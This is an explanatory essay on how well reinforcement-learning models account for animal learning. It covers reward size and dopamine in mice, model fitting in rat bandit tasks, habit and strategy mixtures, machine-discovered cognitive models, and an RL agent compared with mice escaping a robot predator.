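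The gain looks smaller if we measure learning per unit of water. Ten drinks, each 100 times the usual size, contain as much water as 1,000 ordinary rewards. If the fastest mice got the largest drinks, they may have learned little more per microlitre than mice usually do, just as the mice in the spacing experiment learned little more per hour.

The effects of reward size and spacing may also overlap, because a large drink takes longer to swallow and so can lengthen the time between rewards, and longer gaps alone speed up Pavlovian learning. In the comparison between the labyrinth and the wheel, spacing left a 50-fold difference in learning per reward unexplained, but the labyrinth's rewards were also 10 to 20 times as large. If a tenfold difference in size makes each reward ten times as effective, the unexplained difference falls to about fivefold. It would be larger if some of the size effect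 is really a spacing effect, because spacing has already been accounted for. Still, larger rewards greatly reduced the number of trials that mice needed at the wheel, so restraint and an unnatural action cannot be the only reasons why mice usually learn the wheel task slowly.

### Learning, remembering and staying engaged

Gong and colleagues divided the speed of learning into three components and found that large rewards improved all of them: how much a mouse learns from each trial, how much of its improvement it carries over from earlier sessions, and how long it stays engaged in the task.

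An experimenter could easily mistake doing more trials for learning more from each one. Suppose that mice start with a skill of 0 and that each trial closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. A mouse that loses interest after 50 trials ends the day at 0.39, and one that works for 100 trials reaches 0.63. A third mouse works for only 50 trials but closes 2% of the gap each time, and it reaches 0.64. Someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that the second and third mice learned equally fast.

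The skill a mouse can reach also depends on how much it retains overnight. If the first mouse keeps only 60% of its skill, it starts the next day at 0.24 and will never end a session above 0.62, however many days it trains. If it kept 90%, it could reach 0.87.

Engagement was one of the largest sources of variation between the mice, while their learning rates seemed to differ much less. Neuroscience News reports that with ordinary rewards, one mouse might become an expert in a week and another in a month, but with large rewards, all of them learned within a few days. Many mice that seem to learn slowly may therefore have stopped trying.

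RL can model engagement as a choice between attempting the task and resting. Suppose an untrained mouse succeeds on one attempt in ten, an ordinary reward is worth 1, and the effort of each attempt has a value of −0.2. An attempt then brings an average reward of 0.1, which does not make up for the effort, so the mouse does better to rest. But a mouse that rests never learns to succeed more often. If the reward is worth 10, an attempt brings 1 on average, which far outweighs the effort. On this account, large rewards help most at the start, when successes are rare. The account does not explain why mice that got large rewards also remembered more from one day to the next.

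### What a standard model predicts

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a larger reward raises the final value without changing the fraction of it that the animal learns on each trial. Take a learning rate of 0.01 and compare a small reward worth 1 with a large one worth 10:

| Rewards received | Value with small reward | Value with large reward | Share of final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 3% |
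| 33 | 0.28 | 2.82 | 28% |
| 69 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 50% |

Behaviour can nevertheless change much faster with the large reward. Suppose that the animal chooses between a right and a wrong action, that the wrong one has a value of 0, and that it turns values into choices in the same way as the model pigeons that pecked at a light:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × [V(right) − V(wrong)]))

In the model, the animal needs a value of about 0.28 for the right action to choose correctly 80% of the time. It reaches that value after 33 small rewards or 3 large ones. It eventually chooses correctly on 99.3% of trials with the small reward and almost 100% with the large one, a difference that an experimenter would hardly notice. With a fixed learning rate, the model therefore reproduces both an elevenfold gain in speed and similar final performance.

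A faster rise in correct choices therefore does not by itself show that the learning rate has increased. A more direct test would measure something closer to the value itself, such as the dopamine response to a cue, and count the trials that response takes to reach half its final size. With the fixed learning rate in the example, it would take 69 trials for both rewards.

### Had nobody checked before?

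Joshua Dudman, who heads the laboratory, said in his institute's press release, republished by Neuroscience News, that the field had used small rewards for decades and "no one ever checked" whether their size mattered. His claim is not true of animals in general. *Theory meets pigeons* (Rose, Schmidt and colleagues, 2009) tested the question directly and cites work on reward size going back to a 1935 study of chimpanzees.

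Rose and colleagues trained hungry pigeons to choose between red and green in some trials and between blue and yellow in others. The correct colour in one pair gave a bird 4 seconds of access to grain, and the correct colour in the other gave 1.5 seconds. The researchers dropped two of the 12 birds because they had not first shown a reliable preference for the larger reward. The other ten took an average of 3.4 days to reach 75% correct with the large reward and 5.9 days with the small one. They ended up equally accurate with both.

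Rose and colleagues had expected this from TD learning. They simulated an actor-critic, a learner with two parts. The critic learns to predict reward, and the actor uses the critic's prediction errors to adjust how likely it is to choose each action. A larger reward produces larger errors, so the actor changes faster. The simulation used the same learning rates for both rewards, 0.005 for the critic and 0.025 for the actor, and still reproduced the difference between the birds' two learning curves fairly well. The researchers had fitted the actor's settings to the birds' overall speed of learning, but the advantage of the larger reward followed from the algorithm.

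Rose and colleagues' design may have exaggerated the effect, because each bird received both rewards and could compare them. In *Magnitude of reward in selective learning*, Morrison and Porter had some rats run for only 20-milligram pellets, some for only 97-milligram pellets, and some for small pellets on one side of a chamber and large ones on the other. Rats that got both sizes ran more slowly to the small pellets than rats that got only small ones, and faster to the large pellets than rats that got only large ones. Rose and colleagues wanted the birds to compare the rewards, but this makes their result harder to apply to animals that get only one size.

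Psychologists had also argued about whether a larger reward makes animals improve faster or perform better in the end, and the leading learning theorists Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence considered both possibilities. In Morrison and Porter's experiment, the running speeds of rats that each got only one reward size moved closer together over 300 trials, though they had not levelled off when the experiment ended. *Reward magnitude and instrumental responses* (McCain, 1970) compared rewards of 45 and 500 milligrams and found little or no difference after long training. Both results suggest that reward size matters mainly early on, as it did for the mice. But running speed depends on motivation as well as learning, which is why Rose and colleagues counted correct choices instead.

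Dudman's remark is fairer if it refers only to the tasks neuroscientists now use with mice. The paper itself says only that few data exist on the best reward size for any laboratory animal. Gong and colleagues also tested a much wider range of reward sizes than the pigeon study, where the large reward lasted less than three times as long as the small one.

### A longer dopamine signal

Gong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Larger rewards produced more dopamine, and the signal lasted longer while the mice drank. To find out whether the longer signal could speed up learning by itself, the researchers gave mice ordinary rewards and used light to keep their dopamine neurons active for longer. This sped up learning in both tasks where they tried it, the hidden target task and the reaching task.

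| Component | Large reward | Ordinary reward with longer dopamine signal |
|---|---|---|
| Learning per trial | Improved | Improved |
| Retention between sessions | Improved | No improvement |
| Engagement | Improved | Improved |

These mice drank no more than usual at each reward, so neither extra water nor the time needed to swallow it can explain why they learned faster. Something else about a large drink must help mice remember what they learned the day before, perhaps the water itself or another signal in the brain.

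Pavlovian conditioning was an exception. Judging by dopamine activity, larger rewards always improved learning, but the mice did not always show it in their behaviour, and large rewards seemed to interfere with their anticipatory responses.

One possible reason is that preparing for a large drink brings little benefit. A mouse that starts licking before the water arrives may save half a second, which matters if the drop is gone in a moment but less if the mouse will drink for many seconds. In the other tasks, a mouse had to act correctly to get any water, so a larger reward gave it more reason to do so.

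### Dopamine as a learning rate

The standard rule multiplies the learning rate by the prediction error, so raising either one has the same effect when the error is positive. A large, unexpected reward makes the error more positive, so the experiments on reward size cannot easily show whether the extra dopamine represents a larger error or a higher learning rate. When an outcome is worse than expected, a higher learning rate makes the animal change further in the negative direction, while a signal that adds to the error pushes the change in the positive direction.

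Coddington and colleagues used this difference in their 2023 study. Thirsty mice heard a tone, and sweetened water arrived one second after it ended, whatever they did. Over training, the mice learned to collect the water sooner, partly by licking before it came. The researchers called this direct policy learning. In their model, the mouse adjusts its tendency to lick according to a performance error, the difference between how quickly it collected the water and how quickly it expected to. Dopamine in the model sets how much the mouse learns from this error, rather than signaling the error itself.

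The model predicts, oddly, that extra dopamine on trials when the mouse licks early should make it lick less. A mouse that already licks early is close to its best performance, so chance variation usually makes it a little slower than it expected. Suppose its performance error is −0.2 and its learning rate is 0.1. Its tendency to lick early then changes by 0.1 × −0.2 = −0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the change is −0.04, and the mouse should lick less. If extra dopamine instead adds 0.5 to the error, the change is 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.03, and the mouse should lick more.

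To test this, the researchers used brief pulses of light that roughly doubled the normal dopamine response to the water. Five mice got the pulses only on trials when they had licked shortly before the water came, and six only on trials when they had not. The first group ended up licking early less than the second. If dopamine simply strengthened whatever the mouse had just done, the first group should have licked early more. Similarly, among nine mice that got no stimulation, those with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials later prepared for it least. This is consistent with the weak anticipation that Gong and colleagues saw with large rewards.

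Stronger stimulation reversed the result. When Coddington and colleagues used longer and brighter pulses on the early-licking trials of four other mice, the mice licked early more often. In a related experiment, they followed a flash of light with stimulation but no water. The mice's dopamine neurons did not start responding to the flash when the pulses released about as much dopamine as a natural reward, but they did when the pulses released about five times as much. The researchers had to change their model so that a large dopamine signal both raises the learning rate and acts as a positive error.

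This means some of the evidence that dopamine acts as an error signal may come from unnaturally strong stimulation. When Steinberg and colleagues got rats to learn about a light that blocking should have made them ignore, they fired their laser for a full second, while the natural burst in the mice lasted a fifth of a second or less. But the same doubt applies to the work on reward size, because both the large rewards and the added stimulation prolonged the dopamine signal. The laboratory itself says that prolonged signals may do more than set a learning rate, and Gong and colleagues conclude that dopamine's effects depend on its amount and timing.

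Grima, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied a more natural task in *A global learning rate allows rapid emergence of near-optimal foraging*. Untrained, thirsty mice could move freely between six sources of water in an arena about two metres across. The sources differed in how often they gave water, and within tens of minutes the mice divided their visits accordingly. An RL model reproduced their choices if it had a single learning rate for all six sources that changed over time. Dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens followed this learning rate, while dopamine in another part of the striatum did not. When the researchers raised or lowered dopamine in the accumbens, learning changed by about as much as the model predicted.

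The learning-rate proposal comes mainly from Dudman's laboratory, and other laboratories disagree. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, studied rats that adjusted how quickly they learned, much as an ideal observer would when looking for signs that conditions had changed. The rats' behaviour changed strongly with their learning rate, but dopamine release in the accumbens did not. Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026), in *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*, also studied mice foraging for water, and found that dopamine in the ventral striatum signalled a TD error. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that another recent experiment, which replaced real rewards with stimulation of dopamine fibres, supports the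 standard theory. No experiment has yet explained why dopamine followed the learning rate in Dudman's foraging mice but not in Mah and colleagues' rats.

Even if the proposal is right, it only revises the RL model of animal learning. The animal still learns from the difference between what happened and what it expected, and adjusts a policy to do better. Policy learning is a long-established branch of RL, and engineers routinely use algorithms that adjust their own learning rates during training. Coddington and colleagues compare their two dopamine effects to AlphaGo's separate networks for choosing moves and for estimating who was winning.

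Under the revision, the learning rate is not a fixed trait of an animal, because a mouse with a low rate for 3-microlitre drops may have a much higher one for larger drinks. But if theorists can choose a new rate for every reward size, they can fit almost any learning curve, so the theory needs a rule that predicts the rate in advance. For example, researchers could measure how dopamine release and learning change between two reward sizes, then use the dopamine response to a third size to predict how many trials new mice will need to learn.

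## Rats and mice choosing between two options

RL models have best fitted animals' behavior in a task where the animal repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of reward change without warning. This is also the task where the freedom to choose a model's settings matters most. Researchers call it a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and have given versions of it to rats, mice, monkeys, flies and people.

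In one experiment, researchers at Princeton University trained 20 rats whose access to water was restricted. A rat poked its nose into a central port, then into a port on the left or right, and got either water or nothing. Early in training, one side port always gave water, and the two ports swapped roles once the rat had chosen the good one on more than 80% of 50 trials. In the final task, each port's chance of giving water started the session at a random value and drifted up or down after every trial, typically by up to 15 percentage points. The rats made 1,087,140 choices in 1,946 sessions. They usually picked the better port, though not as often as an ideal learner would have.

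### Fitting a model to choices

Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, set out the usual procedure. The model holds a value for each port, starting at 0, and updates both after every trial:

value becomes value + α(β × reward − value)

The reward is 1 for a port that the animal has just chosen and that gave water, and 0 otherwise. The learning rate is α, and β sets how strongly the animal responds to reward. This is Q-learning with forgetting, since the value of a port that the animal ignores fades towards 0. A choice rule like the one in the pigeon model turns the values into a probability:

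P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[value(left) − value(right)]))

Nobody can observe α or β, so a computer program looks for the settings that make the animal's actual choices most probable. Suppose that a rat goes left and gets water, goes left again and gets nothing, and then goes right. With β = 2, two learning rates compare as follows:

| Choice | Probability if α = 0.5 | Probability if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
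| Left (water) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left (nothing) | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Right | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| All three | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The higher learning rate fits better because it lets one failure almost cancel the earlier success. Three choices are far too few to rely on, and real fits use hundreds or thousands. Even then, the program can return values that fit better than similar ones but are not the best overall. Zhu and colleagues prove that the problem is not convex, so several different sets of values may each fit better than any close to them.

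A model with more settings nearly always fits the same data better, so researchers usually fit each model to some sessions and test it on others. A common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the animal's choices. Guessing scores 0.50, and the two models in the table score 0.52 and 0.58.

### Three tendencies in a million choices

The Princeton group began with a table showing how often each rat went left after every possible recent history, rather than with a theory to test, as most researchers do. Each trial can go four ways (left or right, water or nothing), so a table covering the last four trials has 4⁴ = 256 entries. With enough data, no model that uses the same four trials can predict better than the table, so the table shows how good a fit is possible. The researchers then looked for simpler models that did about as well. One that added up the separate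 influence of each past trial was good enough, which ruled out strategies such as "switch after two failures in a row".

Their final model has three parts. Let C be 1 for a left choice and −1 for a right one, and let O be 1 for water and −1 for nothing:

V becomes V + α₁(C × O − V)

H becomes H + α₂(C − H)

G becomes G + α₃(C − C × O − G)

V represents reward seeking. It shifts towards the left port after water there and away from it after a failure there, and it depends mostly on the last few trials. H represents perseveration, the tendency to repeat recent choices whether or not they were rewarded, and it depends on trials further back. G changes most slowly. A failure on the left moves it towards +2 and water on the left moves it towards 0, so over many trials it favours the port where the rat has failed more often. The choice rule uses a weighted sum of the three, plus a fixed preference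 for one side.

The researchers compared G to the gambler's fallacy, in which people think that a run of losses makes a win more likely. They knew of no earlier report of it in such tasks, and it might be peculiar to their rats or equipment. But removing any of the three parts made the predictions worse, and adding a fourth did not improve them. Reward seeking is close to an ordinary RL rule. Perseveration is closer to Thorndike's law of exercise, under which animals repeat what they have often done.

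### When repetition looks like learning

Repetition is easy to mistake for learning from reward. Suppose a rat goes left five times and finds water on the first, second and fourth trials. The table shows three learners, each with a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1 for finding water. One uses ordinary RL, one learns from water but ignores failures, and one gets into the habit of going left whether or not it finds water.

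| Trial | Result | Ordinary RL | RL ignoring failures | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Water | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | Water | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 5 | Nothing | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

If the right port has a value of 0, all three learners favour the left throughout. The habit learner ignores the water, but one of the RL models would still fit its choices well. A researcher who fitted only RL models might therefore conclude that the rat learned more from success than from failure.

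Unrewarded choices distinguish the learners, because they weaken the ordinary RL learner's preference for the chosen option but strengthen the habit of choosing it. An experimenter could also force the rat's choice by lighting only the left port for ten trials and giving no water. On the next free choice, reward seeking would then push the rat to the right, while habit would push it to the left if forced choices build habits.

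Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, used failures in this way to reanalyse seven datasets from 594 people. The participants learned which of three keys went with each picture, in sets of two to six pictures. With few pictures, they avoided keys that had already proved wrong. With six, most groups seemed to learn nothing from their mistakes, since when they pressed a wrong key, they had pressed it about as often before as the other wrong one. In two groups, people's later errors were mostly on the wrong key they had already pressed more often. An RL learner should instead become less likely to repeat a mistake the more often it has made it.

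The best model in every dataset combined two processes. Working memory stored the latest result at once but forgot it quickly and could hold only a few pictures. A slower habit strengthened whichever key the person had pressed for that picture, right or wrong. The habit is useless by itself, but the two together learn well. Suppose that memory makes half of the choices and picks the better of two options 80% of the time, while habit makes the other half and picks each option as often as the person has picked it in the past. If p is the long-run share of good choices:

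p = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × p

The solution is p = 0.8, so the habit ends up picking the good option 80% of the time. It does this without ever using rewards, because it copies choices that memory has already improved.

Collins's participants learned from reward, since they used the feedback through working memory. The analysis challenges the idea that they also built up a value slowly from many rewards. It may not apply to animals that spend weeks on one task, but it raises a doubt about the Princeton rats. Their reward seeking depended only on the last few trials, so it might also reflect a short-term memory of where the water was.

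### Mice that change strategy

Researchers fitting a model also usually assume that the animal follows one strategy throughout. Le, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, tested mice on a wheel-turning task. Turning the wheel in the correct direction always brought a reward, and the correct direction switched every 15 to 25 turns. The very simple solution is to keep turning the same way until one turn goes unrewarded, then switch.

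The mice improved with practice but never settled on this strategy. Even when one direction was rewarded every time, they occasionally tried the other. According to Neuroscience News' *Mice in Maze Shed New Light on Rodent Learning and Cognition*, 17 of the 21 mice moved between better and worse ways of handling a switch. Some of these resembled model-free RL with a lot of exploration, and others resembled what a mouse would do if it had worked out the rule. The mice may have sometimes forgotten the rule, or they may have been checking whether it had changed, which would be sensible outside a laboratory.

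Averaging over a mixture of fast and slow switches can make an animal appear to learn in a way it never does. If a mouse switches at once after half of the reversals and takes ten trials after the other half, its average curve rises partway at once and then more slowly, and a researcher might fit it with a single moderate learning rate.

Strategies can also change with training. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, 18 mice moved between two water ports, only one of which worked at a time. The working port gave water on 90% of pokes, and there was a 30% chance that it would then stop working and the other would start. Suppose that a mouse gets water and its next poke fails. The port has switched with a probability of:

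0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81

If a mouse infers which port is working, the number of drinks it had before the last one shouldn't affect how long it waits, because the last drink already proved that the port was working. A mouse that relied on a stored value would wait longer at a port that had given it more water. The mice did this in the first three days but much less by days 10 to 12, apparently because they had begun to infer which port was working.

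*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports a similar result in mice performing a two-armed bandit task where the better side switched. Models that updated a belief about the task's hidden state predicted both the mice's choices and their dopamine release better than standard RL models. The dopamine could still signal a prediction error, but one that the mouse calculates from its beliefs about the task.

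### How much of training follows reward?

The models so far describe animals that already know the task. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, studied 13 mice while they were still learning the International Brain Laboratory's wheel task, over about 6,000 trials each. They described a mouse's policy at each moment with two weights, one for its preference for a side and one for how strongly the striped patch guided it. They then estimated how the weights changed from trial to trial, and how much of the change followed a learning rule called REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly. For the side preference, the rule is:

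change towards the chosen side = α × (reward − baseline) × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the mouse would make the choice it made, so the mouse learns more from choices it was unlikely to make. In the simplest version the baseline is 0, and the mouse learns only from correct choices. On average, only 30% of the change in the mice's policies was in the direction this version prescribes. The rest counted as noise, which includes any learning that the rule doesn't describe. When Ashwood and colleagues simulated a mouse that did use REINFORCE, with some random variation added, the figure was still only 53%, so the 30% is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems.

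When the researchers let each weight have its own learning rate and baseline, the figure rose to 92%. But the best-fitting baselines were often below 0 or above 1, which makes little sense for an animal trying to get more water. Suppose α is 0.1, p is 0.6 and the baseline is −1. A correct choice then moves the mouse 0.08 towards the side it chose, and a wrong choice still moves it 0.04 towards that side. The mouse is partly learning from reward and partly repeating its previous choices. With a baseline above 1, it would become less likely to repeat a choice, even a correct one.

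Ashwood and colleagues did not explain why such baselines fit. Their model had no separate term for repeating or alternating choices, so the baselines may have captured those tendencies instead. The 92% is therefore not necessarily the share of training that followed reward.

### Letting a computer find the model

Researchers can test only the models that somebody has thought of. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, instead trained very small neural networks to predict an animal's next choice. The networks for animals usually had one to four units, each holding one number that changed after every trial. They predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice more accurately than over 30 RL and Bayesian models did, although Ji-An and colleagues call some of the gains "numerically modest". A network with one or two units has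 40 to 80 adjustable settings, compared with 2 to 10 in the older models, and needed 500 to 3,000 trials from an animal to outperform them.

The networks were so small that the researchers could see what each network had learned. In one monkey, failure moved its preference towards indifference, as in model-free RL, whereas a Bayesian learner would treat failure on one side as evidence for the other. The new finding was that when a choice failed, its value drifted towards the value of the other option and not towards zero. If the two options are worth 0.8 and 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, an ordinary RL learner lowers the first value to 0.40 after a failure and now prefers the other option. With the drift, the value falls only to 0.65, and repeated failures bring the monkey closer to indifference but never make it prefer the other option. With this one change, a standard RL model predicted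 almost as well as the two-unit network.

Another approach is to have a language model write the theory. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used one to write and repeatedly revise short computer programs, keeping those that best predicted choices. In three species, the programs did better than the best models that people had written. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, extended the search to five datasets and added a second stage that simplified the programs. Before simplification, the average probability that the programs gave to the actual choices was higher than for the best handmade model by:

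| Dataset | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People choosing among four options | 5.8 |
| Rats in a task with an intermediate step | 1.4 |
| Flies choosing between two odours | 0.51 |
| The Princeton rats | 0.50 |
| Monkeys choosing among three pictures | 0.47 |

For the Princeton rats, the comparison was with the three-part model, which had already outperformed Q-learning in every rat, so the gain over standard RL was larger. A difference of half a percentage point per choice also compounds over a session, which averaged about 560 choices. If one model gives each choice a probability of 65% and another gives it 65.5%, the second makes the whole session about 70 times as probable.

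Like the three-part model, the programs for these rats had several learning systems, but these systems influenced one another. The programs also stored a separate value for each port, while the three-part model combined the values into one number. Two careful searches of the same data therefore produced different accounts of what a rat keeps track of.

In people, the latest reward for an option replaced its old value, much as in working memory. Each reward also slightly raised the values of the options the person had not chosen. Together these imply that a good result makes people repeat a choice on the next trial, while good results from further back make them more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues checked for this pattern, which standard RL does not predict, and found it. They used the same data, however, and say the real test of such a model is a very different experiment. Eckstein,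 Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, also question whether a few slowly updated values can sum up what people remember about past rewards.

The programs differed considerably between datasets. If brains run an RL algorithm, it may differ between a fly choosing an odour and a person pressing a key.

### Deciding when to leave

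Many models can explain the same choices, but experimenters can also measure and change the supposed teaching signal. In the foraging experiment by Kingsbury and colleagues, mice collected water from a patch and had to decide when to leave. Some environments were rich in water and others were poor. The mice considered the latest reward, how much water the patch had been giving, and what they had come to expect, and they stayed longer in patches in a rich environment.

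Under a simple rule for maximising the average rate of reward, a mouse would compare its patch with the average for its surroundings and, after the same recent rewards, leave sooner when the surroundings were rich. Instead, the mice's expectations seemed to keep them where they were. Their bias towards staying changed over time in the same way as a value learned by temporal-difference learning, and dopamine in the ventral striatum matched the corresponding prediction error. The researchers reproduced the bias by stimulating dopamine neurons to imitate a reward.

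The result is good evidence for RL because three kinds of observation agree. One of them is an intervention, in which an artificial reward signal changed the mice's decisions in the way the learned values predicted. A habit of staying put could explain long visits, but not this change.

### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Critics can object that RL explains too much, because a theorist can always invent a reward to fit what an animal did. If the animal chooses at random, the theorist can assign every action the same value, and if it behaves differently on different occasions, the theorist can treat them as different states. The theorist can also explain a rat's return to a losing port by assuming that the rat finds returning there rewarding.

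When an experiment provides no reward, theorists commonly assume that the animal is maximising an intrinsic one, such as information. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, discuss this as a way to fit an animal's spontaneous sequences of movements into RL. The theorist can also include earlier actions in the state.

*Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* treats dopamine as the reward. The researchers recorded mice exploring with no task and no food or water to earn, and used Q-learning to model them as if they chose each movement to get more dopamine. The researchers measured this reward rather than picking it arbitrarily, and artificially raising dopamine also changed which movements the mice made. But if dopamine signals a prediction error, an animal that maximised it would be seeking outcomes better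 than it expected, rather than as much food and water as possible.

There are limits to what a single reward can represent. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that the idea that all goals amount to maximising one number holds only under certain assumptions, which fail if, for example, an animal cannot compare two of its goals. Or suppose that a rat prefers the left port to the right one until an experimenter adds a third port, and then prefers the right. No fixed values for left and right can produce both preferences. A theorist who is free to redefine the states can remove this difficulty by treating left-with-two-ports and left-with-three-ports as different options.

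### What makes an RL model testable

An RL theorist can accept all of this and reply that RL is a framework for building models, so asking whether RL is true makes no more sense than asking whether algebra is true. But each model built with it can still be wrong. For example, Q-learning with water as the reward and the two ports as the actions implies that failing to get water never makes a thirsty rat more likely to repeat a choice. Researchers can test this prediction by looking for perseveration, which violates it.

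This reply is sound as long as the researcher fixes the reward and the states beforehand, on independent grounds. The model should then predict sessions it was not fitted to about as well as a flexible benchmark, such as the Princeton table or a small neural network. If it does much worse, it is missing something, even if it beats every rival the researcher included. It should also behave like the animal when it makes its own choices. Kasenberg and colleagues simulated their handmade models, which failed to reproduce many features of the real behaviour. Matching the animal's behaviour under a new intervention, as in the foraging study, is stronger evidence still.

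But if only particular models can be wrong, then a good fit in one task is a success only for the model that fits, not for RL in general. People can still judge the framework by whether it keeps producing models that predict new results or mostly acquires extra parts to accommodate old ones. Extra parts do not guarantee a good fit. The most elaborate RL model that the Princeton group tried had ten adjustable settings, some of them redundant, with separate learning rates for success and failure and for chosen and unchosen ports. It predicted the choices of each of the 20 rats less well than the three-part model, which had seven settings.

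## Mice and artificial agents in the same predator maze

Researchers can compare RL with animal learning by looking for an algorithm that reproduces an animal's choices, or by giving a standard algorithm the animal's task and seeing what it learns to do. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, using a task in which mice had to reach water while a robot chased them. The RL agent trained on this task succeeded nearly as often as the mice but moved through the arena very differently.

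### The arena and the agent

The arena was a hexagon 2.34 metres across, with obstacles that a mouse could hide behind. Eight thirsty mice entered on one side and got water on the other. A robot predator drove towards a mouse whenever it had a clear line of sight, and otherwise to a random spot hidden from its current position. If it came within 27.5 cm, it blew air at the mouse. Lai, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*, explain that loud white noise masked the sound of the robot, so the mice had to look for it. The robot moved at about a third of the mice's speed.

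Han and colleagues built a simulation with the same layout and rules for the robot. Their agent got a reward of +1 for reaching the goal without being caught and −1 for an air puff. They made the reward and penalty equal in size because they considered both the water and the puff fairly mild. The agent chose a move every quarter of a second. Its input always included its own position and its distance from the goal, but included the robot's position only when no obstacle was in the way.

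The main algorithm, TD-MPC2, combines model-based planning with temporal-difference learning:

1. A neural network turns the agent's observations into a short list of numbers.
2. A learned model predicts how each action would change those numbers and what reward it would bring.
3. The agent tries out many three-action sequences in the model. It scores each one by its predicted rewards plus the learned value of the situation at the end.
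4. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.
5. The agent stores what happened in a memory called a replay buffer. Training repeatedly draws samples from this buffer to correct the model and the values.

Training lasted 100,000 steps, or about seven hours at the mice's pace.

### Similar success by different routes

| Measure | Mice | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% |
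| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Runs mostly along a wall | about 70% | 0% |
| Runs with a wait near the entrance | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average steps per run | 14.04 | 7.09 |

The places that the mice and the agent visited overlapped by only 20.9%. The agent headed almost straight for the goal, even when it did not know where the robot was. Mice often paused first near the entrance or behind obstacles. The average run lengths leave out runs of more than 50 steps, so they do not include the longest waits.

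Han and colleagues also report that the mice avoided the robot after a single encounter, while the agent typically needed several air puffs. This comparison favours the mice, because in the procedure Lai and colleagues describe, mice first spent several days learning the arena without the robot. When the robot appeared, they only had to learn about it, whereas the agent had to learn about the robot, the layout and the effects of its own movements all at once.

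### Was the reward to blame?

Han and colleagues say that their agent lacked an instinct for self-preservation. A natural explanation is that the penalty was too small, since with rewards of +1 and −1, any route that succeeds more than half of the time is better than staying put. But even these rewards favour caution if caution works. The discount factor was 0.995 per step, so waiting costs very little. If every run ends in either +1 or −1, a 7-step run with an 80% chance of success is worth:

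(0.80 − 0.20) × 0.995⁷ = 0.58

A 14-step run with an 86% chance is worth:

(0.86 − 0.14) × 0.995¹⁴ = 0.67

The slower run would still be the better choice if it succeeded just over 81% of the time. The small penalty alone therefore does not explain why the agent hurried. Either mouse-like caution gave almost no protection against the simulated robot, or the agent never found a cautious policy that would have earned more reward.

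Two model-free algorithms also learned to take direct routes after enough training. This suggests that caution did not increase reward in the simulation, although all three algorithms could have missed the same better policy. Han and colleagues trained another RL algorithm only on recordings of the mice, and it learned to wait and to follow their routes. They could test whether the mice's caution increases the agent's reward by running that policy in the simulation and counting the captures.

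### Making the agent more cautious

The researchers then made two changes to TD-MPC2. The first altered how the agent learned from bad experiences. In short experiments, the agent learned best when bad experiences made up half of each training sample. In longer training, the researchers relied mainly on multiplying the penalties in the samples by 200. This made the agent explore more widely and follow walls more, but it still did not wait at the entrance.

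In effect, the penalty for an air puff was now 200 times the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that could stay safe by not moving should set out only if its chance of success was above 200/201, or 99.5%. The mice kept setting out although they were caught on 14% of runs. If staying put has a value of 0 and the mice judged the odds correctly, a puff cannot have been more than about six times as bad for them as the water was good (0.86 / 0.14 = 6.1). The factor of 200 is therefore not a plausible estimate of how much mice dislike the puff.

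The second change lowered the value of situations in which some actions were much better than others. Han and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the next value in the temporal-difference rule, so that the agent learned towards this target:

target = r + γ × [Q(next, chosen action) − c × variance of Q(next, action) across actions]

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers used 0.1 and 0.2. For example, when the robot is far away, four possible moves might be worth 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The variance is 0.0025, so with c = 0.2 the situation is worth about 0.90. When the robot is close, two of the moves might lead to capture and be worth −1 each, while the other two are still worth 0.9. The variance rises to 0.90 and the value of the situation falls to 0.72, although the best move is still worth 0.9. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations where a wrong move could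 lead to capture.

Han and colleagues call this a penalty on uncertainty, but the variance mainly measures how much depends on the choice of move. In the example, the agent has an exact value for each move. The variance also includes some real uncertainty, because the researchers calculated it across five networks that could give the same move different values.

With both changes, the overlap with the mice rose to 86.1%. The agent waited near the entrance on 32.4% of runs and took 13.89 steps on average, both close to the figures for the mice. It still used the centre of the arena more than the mice did and stayed less close to the walls. Han and colleagues do not give its success rate, so it is unclear whether the added caution made it safer.

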